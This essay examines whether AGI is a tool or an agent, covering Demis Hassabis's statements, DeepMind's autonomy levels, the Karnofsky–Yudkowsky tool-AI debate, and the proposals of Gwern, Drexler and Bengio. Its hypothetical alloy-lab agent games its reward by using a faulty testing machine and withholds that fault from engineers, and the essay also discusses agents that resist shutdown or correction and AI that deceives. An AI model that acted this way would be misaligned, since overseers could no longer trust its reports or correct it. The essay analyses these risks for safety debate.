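In the Davos interview, Hassabis said he expected people to be delegating whole tasks to agents by the end of 2026. He also described a "universal assistant" that would work across a user's computer, phone and smart glasses, recommend things and handle administrative chores. Delegating to such an assistant differs from using a calculator because the assistant chooses how to reach the result the user asks for.

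In the same interview he distinguished the danger that people might use AI to do harm from the "technological risk" that arose as systems became "more autonomous, more agentic" and approached AGI. A hammer poses only the first danger, because it does not become more autonomous.

In May, a week after Google's developer conference, he told a reporter that the coming year of agents would be "a little bit like a practice run". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reports that he wanted governments and economists to treat it as preparation for AGI, which he then expected around 2030 or possibly 2029. Experience with agents is useful preparation only if AGI resembles them, so the remark implies that he expects AGI to act for itself, much as agents do, but far more capably.

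He also said that coding agents were already making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement", but that systems were not yet improving on their own. He said all the leading laboratories were working towards that, and that it would bring risks as well as faster research.

In the July essay, Hassabis writes that AGI could be the ultimate tool for science and medicine, but also that people will need safeguards to "maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". He proposes precautions that people don't take with ordinary scientific instruments. A standards body would receive the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and could test agents for signs of deception and attempts to get round safety measures. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

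Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects the risks to come from the major laboratories' future models, including Google DeepMind's, as well as from models that anyone can download and modify.

He comes closest to reconciling the two in this essay. After describing AGI's potential as a tool, he adds that "in order to achieve this" the field must get the technical foundations right. On this reading, people must be able to control AGI reliably before it can be the ultimate tool, and he does not claim that this will happen automatically. This makes his statements consistent, but none of them explains how people would keep control of a system that pursues long-term goals by itself, or whether he would still call it a tool if their control were only partial.

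In an October interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in Chinese by 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped to sit down with his AGI system and some great human scientists and try to work out the next level of physics. This sounds more like the collaborator he had mentioned earlier in *Daedalus*. He calls the system his, as he might a tool, but he describes it as taking part in the discussion.

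### Legg, Manyika and the new leadership

Legg has emphasised tools less in his published work. His measure of intelligence scores an agent by how well it achieves goals, and the safety paper he co-wrote treats an AI that pursues the wrong goals as one of the main dangers. In 2026, he, Manyika and Hassabis introduced the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about a world with AGI. They wrote that AGI is near and that people from many disciplines urgently need to think about its "profound implications for humanity".

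Several of the institute's essays treat advanced AI as something that acts. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, for example, want developers to keep models' reasoning readable so that they can monitor it for scheming and deception, which a tool like a calculator isn't capable of. The institute says that these essays express their authors' ideas, not Google's official view.

Manyika, who interviewed Hassabis about AI as a tool, co-wrote an essay with Bratton and others that describes AI very differently. They write that people must learn to "orchestrate, govern, and live within" a network of AI agents and other people. Although orchestrating agents could still count as using them, living within a network is more like belonging to a society or an economy, which people can influence but don't pick up and put down as they would a tool.

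In August 2026, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory as senior vice-president, according to Google's announcement, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the changes to delayed model releases and a series of prominent departures. According to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), Hassabis said that AGI was "close at hand" and that leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on its broader development.

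His views therefore still matter, but what Google DeepMind builds now depends more on Kavukcuoglu. Gemini is already moving from only answering users towards acting for them, as Montti reported in September.

### Why he speaks in both ways

Hassabis mentioned both tools and agents in the Davos interview, at Stanford and in the July essay. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that he adjusts his words to his audience, talking about tools to the public and about agents to specialists. That explanation would be more plausible if he avoided the word "tool" with investors or technical colleagues, or avoided mentioning agents to people worried about AI.

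Another explanation is that the word "tool" reassures people by suggesting that somebody is in control, and Google has a commercial interest in public trust. Hassabis has admitted to choosing his words for effect, but the example he gave Axios was his remark that humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity", which he had made a little provocative so that people would take AGI more seriously. When Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, asked him about the public's negative view of AI, he said that people were right to be concerned and did not tell them that it was only a tool. He also criticised some of his peers for being too certain in public and suggested that some of their messages might serve other purposes, such as raising money. Better evidence for the reassurance theory would be internal advice to use the word because it calms people, or a habit of using it to dismiss questions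 about control.

A third explanation is that he has a sequence in mind, with tools first and something else later. He has described two such sequences. In *Daedalus*, tools become collaborators after about a decade. In the Stanford answer, a society that already has intelligent tools decides whether to build conscious beings. Neither sequence puts agents in the later stage, and it would be hard to put them there because people already use agents.

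The dates are also hard to reconcile. A decade from early 2026 ends in 2036, but by October Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or by about 2029. Taken literally, the two forecasts mean that people would use AGI as a tool for around seven years before it became a collaborator. He may not have updated the older figure. If Google DeepMind planned to move in stages, it would probably say what had to be true before each new stage began, such as which tests of control an agent must pass before it may work unsupervised for a month. His proposed standards body could set such conditions, but under the essay's proposal its tests would apply to every model above a certain level of ability, whether people use it as a tool or a collaborator.

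The simplest explanation is that he uses the word loosely. At Stanford he called AGI a tool, and a few minutes later he called the chatbots in the students' hands "the most powerful tools anyone's got". Since he was young he has thought of AI as a way to answer the big questions of physics, and "ultimate tool" is mostly shorthand for that. Loose usage explains every statement in the table except his advice to build the first systems as tools, where he was deliberately distinguishing intelligence from consciousness. This explanation would look less likely if he began refusing to call some systems tools because of how they behave, for example by saying that an agent that resists being switched off is no longer a tool.

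## In what sense a reward-maximising agent could be a tool

AlphaZero could never have resisted its developers when they switched it off. Its only actions were legal moves in a board game, and no move affected the computer that ran it. An agent that can spend money, send messages and run a laboratory has many more options, so whether it stays a tool depends partly on what it can reach and who can stop it. The systems and proposals differ widely on both points:

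| System | Who sets the reward | Human data | How far ahead it looks | Acts outside a simulator? | Who can stop or redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Game designers, through the score | None | Later points, discounted | No | Researchers |
| AlphaGo | The rules of Go | 30 million positions | End of the game | Only to play matches | Researchers |
| AlphaZero, MuZero | The rules of the game | None | End of the game or later points | Only to play matches | Researchers |
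| XLand agents | Researchers, through generated goals | None | End of a short task | No | Researchers |
| AlphaProof | Researchers, through Lean | Text, proofs and about a million problems | End of the proof | No | Researchers |
| Gemini | Google, through programs and AI models that mark answers | Enormous | End of an answer or task | Yes, when it uses software | Google and the user |
| Silver and Sutton's agent (2025) | A network that adapts to the user | Amount left open | Months or years | Yes | The user, through feedback |
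| Ineffable's superlearner | Not disclosed | None | Not disclosed | At first only in simulation | The company |

Wherever the reward is known, people chose either the reward itself or the procedure that calculates it. The agent then found ways to earn it that nobody had written down. In that respect, the 2025 programme continues the work on games.

Unlike the agents in that work, agents in this programme can affect how their reward is determined. A Go-playing agent cannot change how the rules count territory, but a health assistant can influence both the step counter that supplies its reward and the user whose feedback adjusts it. Silver and Sutton accept that letting agents act alone for long periods requires "a high bar of trust and responsibility".

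### From tool to agent in five steps

Google DeepMind researchers had already separated what a system can do from how independently it works. In their 2023 paper "Levels of AGI", Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues rate ability by performance and breadth. AlphaZero and AlphaFold both count as superhuman but narrow. A different scale covers autonomy, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such definitions, explains that it is based on the role an AI plays when it works with a user. It runs from 0, where people do everything without AI, to 5:

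| Level | Role of the AI | Who does what | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the whole task and automates minor parts | A grammar checker |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | AlphaFold, AlphaProof, Gemini answering a question |
| 3 | Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Gemini in a long coding session, AlphaZero as a training partner |
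| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | Silver and Sutton's health assistant |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Their laboratory agent; DQN, AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero, the XLand agents and the superlearner inside their own worlds |

Morris and colleagues did not rate most of these systems for autonomy, so the last column involves some judgement. AlphaZero appears twice because the levels describe how a system is used. In a match it chooses every move itself, but a chess player can also study with it. The paper's example for level 4 is scientific discovery with a system such as one that predicts protein folding. AlphaFold fits level 2 better, since it does nothing until a biologist enters a sequence. Both levels are above the one labelled "tool" on Google DeepMind's scale, although AlphaFold is the standard example of AI as a tool for science.

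According to Morris and colleagues, greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but does not require them. A company could build AGI and still offer it only as a consultant. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design decision. In its running example, the model, the software it can use and its surroundings stay the same at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. On this view, AGI would remain a tool only as long as developers and customers kept choosing that role for it.

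Morris and colleagues assume that a system at level 5, the top of the scale, can act in line with people's wishes without constant oversight and consult them when necessary. They also list misalignment among the risks at that level. The scale therefore shows where an autonomous assistant would belong if it worked properly, without explaining how to build one.

### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started the argument over whether AGI should be a tool or an agent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AGI, assumed an AGI would act to maximise something. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no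 reason to trick anyone into taking the first one.

Karnofsky described two programs, an agent and a tool, that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. *Tools versus agents* illustrates the benefit with an AI asked to prevent human suffering, which might come up with two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. If the AI is a tool, a person chooses between them.

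One objection was that a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky answered that it could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend what else to collect. He added that people could let it gather some kinds of data by itself once their checks had stopped finding problems. He thought such a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. An AI might also propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer when nobody can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. The program has to select what to tell people, so its designers need a rule for that selection. If the rule favours explanations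 that lead to good results, a false explanation may score best because it gets the user to act, while a rule that favours explanations users find satisfying may teach the program to satisfy them.

This weakens Karnofsky's argument most on problems that are too hard for people to check, which is where the argument matters most. The pause before a plan is carried out is still an advantage, because the user can show the plan to an expert or ask a different system before a bad one does any harm.

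Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally gives advice, pointing out that a computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without the user's approval. He listed Hassabis among the AGI developers who did not regard tool AI as the obvious answer. This 2012 report is second-hand, but it fits DeepMind's work at the time, which focused on agents.

*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a later online discussion, treats Karnofsky's "default picture" as a forecast that people can check. He was right that the two steps can be separated. A chatbot only displays text, but a fairly simple program that runs its output as commands turns the same model into an agent, and developers have built such programs. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had suspected the distinction between tools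 and agents was why so few experts worried about AI's values. After getting to know the field better, he no longer thought they had such a reason.

### Gwern's case that agents will win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern accepts that tools might be safer but argues that people will abandon them anyway, partly for economic reasons. If a person's checks take up a share h of the time a process needs, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, for example, a faster AI can at most double the system's speed. As the AI improves, its owner therefore gains more by removing the person.

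The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that by around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. For example, a medical trial that shifts patients towards the more promising treatments can reach a conclusion with fewer patients than a trial with a fixed plan. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool on every problem, and better wherever actions help, because it can always decline to act and just give answers.

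The proof holds only if the agent learns when to hold back, as Gwern acknowledges. More importantly, the proof concerns how well the agent achieves its own objective. If the reward is slightly wrong, an agent that is better at earning it may serve the user worse than a tool that only displays its calculation.

The economic argument also depends on the job. Suppose a laboratory test takes five days, or 120 hours, and a scientist spends one hour deciding whether to approve it. Removing the scientist would speed up the cycle by less than 1%, a small gain for giving up control. But if the laboratory runs 200 tests at once, the same scientist needs 200 hours to review them, which is longer than the tests take. The pressure to remove people is weakest for a few slow experiments and strongest for large automated laboratories, which would benefit most from an agent. Gwern expects law and the fear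 of rare disasters to slow the change in some fields, but not to reverse it.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general intelligence could consist of many services, including one that develops new services, instead of one giant tool or one giant agent. Some of these services would be agents, such as self-driving cars, but each would have a limited job.

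Many researchers expect an agent with almost any goal to seek resources and protect itself, because both usually help it achieve the goal. In his argument about safety, Drexler points out that this applies to goals that reach far into the future. Acquiring a power station would not help a program translate a sentence, however intelligent the program became. He argues that nearly all practical tasks have similar natural limits in scope and time, and that training can penalise effort wasted on anything else.

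Drexler does not object to reinforcement learning and, like Turner, denies that an agent trained by it must seek reward. But he prefers the way self-driving cars learn from experience. They send their data to a central developer, who trains new software and can test it before release. N cars collect a given amount of experience in about 1/N of the time one car would take. Silver and Sutton's assistant, by contrast, learns throughout its own long stream of experience, so there is no natural moment to test it.

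However, some customers want the kind of open-ended goal that Drexler's model leaves out. His own example is an RL system with access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. The services model doesn't prevent anyone from building such a system, and the services would make it easier to build. "Improve my health over the next ten years" is a more benign request, but it also has no natural limit in scope.

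Language models fit only part of Drexler's picture. He thought it implausible that one undifferentiated system would be the best way to provide both witty conversation and skilful driving, and expected broad abilities to come from combining focused components. Yet a single Gemini model converses, translates and writes code, though people mostly use it for one limited task at a time. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later review of his report, Drexler judged that the report's general model fitted reality "quite well", although language models were far from anything he had anticipated.

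### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build powerful AI that is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that explain the available data, and the other weighs those theories to answer questions. Its output is a probability, such as a 70% chance that a drug will lower blood pressure. Cohen is the researcher who argued that an advanced agent would take control of its own reward.

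Several features are meant to keep the system from becoming an agent. It learns from a fixed set of data and changes only its own parameters, with no reward that depends on events in the world. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. It also gives shorter theories a higher prior probability, much as Legg and Hutter's measure gives simpler environments more weight. A theory that needed ten more bits to encode a hidden goal would have a prior probability 1,024 times lower. This is nearly the opposite of the 2025 programme, in which one agent accumulates experience for years and acts on it.

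Bengio and colleagues concede that a system can influence the world just by answering. An election forecast may change how people vote, and if several forecasts would each come true once published, the system in effect chooses among them. They suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. They also warn that asking for plans of action could bring back the dangers of agents, and that anyone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations into the next question.

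That last point is the most serious difficulty because, as Gwern argues, somebody would have a reason to do it. The proposal is also still a research plan, while companies already sell agents. But it does not require everyone to give up agents. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a set threshold.

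### Finding a stronger material

These designs differ a lot, even on the same task. Silver and Sutton mention an agent that looks for a stronger material and gets its reward from a materials simulator. Suppose a company wants a stronger alloy for aircraft parts and has records of 5,000 past tests.

With a predictor, the company trains a network on those records to estimate an alloy's strength from its recipe. Engineers list 100,000 possible recipes, the network scores them, and the engineers make and test the top 20. They may skip a high-scoring recipe that contains a toxic metal. The network will be wrong about recipes unlike any in the records, but it has no influence over what happens next.

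A question-answering model of Bengio's kind would also suggest experiments. Suppose it gives equal probability to two theories, that strength depends mainly on the size of the metal's grains or mainly on its carbon content. Test X would produce a strong sample 90% of the time if the grain theory is right and 10% of the time if the carbon theory is right. Test Y would produce one 95% of the time under either theory. The expected information from a test is the average reduction in uncertainty:

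Test X: 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Test Y: 1 − 1 = 0 bits

The model recommends X, even though Y is much more likely to yield a strong sample, because the engineers would learn nothing from Y about which theory is right. The engineers decide whether to run X, and they enter the result.

Now suppose the company gives an agent six months, a budget and a robotic laboratory. The agent's reward for each sample is the amount by which the sample's measured strength exceeds the company's current best of 1,000 megapascals. The agent chooses the recipes, orders the metals, runs the furnace and learns from each result. It may spend the first month on tests like X, which earn little reward but lead to better alloys later. This ability to plan ahead is its main advantage over a system that only looks for the next strong sample. It also makes the agent harder to supervise, since an engineer who sees four weeks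 of weak samples can't easily tell whether the plan is working.

The laboratory has two testing machines, and one reads 8% too high. The agent gets a reward of 30 for a real improvement of 3% tested on the accurate machine, but 80 for testing the company's existing alloy on the faulty one. It will therefore learn to send its samples to the faulty machine, much as the fitness assistant learned to recommend drumming. A simulator would not solve the problem, because the agent could find recipes whose strength the simulator overestimates.

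The faulty machine would also mislead the other two systems if its readings were in their data, but neither can send it more samples.

| | Predictor | Question-answering model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Company | Company | Company |
| Who proposes recipes or tests | Engineers | Model | Agent |
| Who chooses the next test | Engineers | Engineers | Agent |
| Who runs it | Engineers | Engineers | Agent |
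| Where a person can step in | Before every test | Before every test | At limits set in advance, or by halting the run |
| Serves the company's purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes, if measured strength is what the company wants |
| Only gives answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Under reliable control | Yes | Yes, while engineers really check | Not guaranteed |

Whether a system is conscious, which also bears on whether it is only a tool, does not depend on any of these choices.

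The arrangement in the middle column depends on people staying involved. If the engineers approve every suggestion without reading it, and a program enters the results, the company has built a loop that runs by itself. That loop would still differ from the agent in one useful way, because it would select tests for how informative they are, and a high reading would not count as a reward in itself.

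The company can make the agent safer without giving up its speed. It could ban toxic metals, cap each order, and require approval for any new type of experiment. It could also have the final alloy tested by an outside laboratory that the agent cannot influence. That test would expose the faulty machine, though perhaps only after six months of wasted work.

### Whether autonomy and service are compatible

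There is a good case that an autonomous agent can be a tool in the sense of serving somebody's purpose. The aircraft company wants an alloy but doesn't want to choose each furnace temperature, so it would use the agent for the same reason it would hire a contractor. The agent's reward exists only because the company asked for something. AlphaProof shows that this can work, although its proofs are trustworthy because Lean checks them, not because AlphaProof is restrained.

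The argument against calling such an agent a tool is that it may not be reliable. Few purposes can be checked as rigorously as Lean checks a proof. The company wanted an alloy that is strong, affordable, safe to handle and still sound after 20 years in the air, but it rewarded the agent for one reading from one machine. The company can add the other requirements as it thinks of them, but nobody yet knows how to keep an agent that plans better than its supervisors from resisting such corrections, as Byrnes warned.

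Both arguments can be right, because they answer different questions. A reward-maximising agent can be useful, and companies can already treat agents as tools for limited tasks with an independent check. As tasks get longer and checks get weaker, whether an agent is a tool depends more on its own behaviour. In the alloy laboratory, for example, it would matter whether the agent told the engineers about the faulty machine. An agent trained only on the readings has no reason to tell them, since every honest report would reduce its reward.
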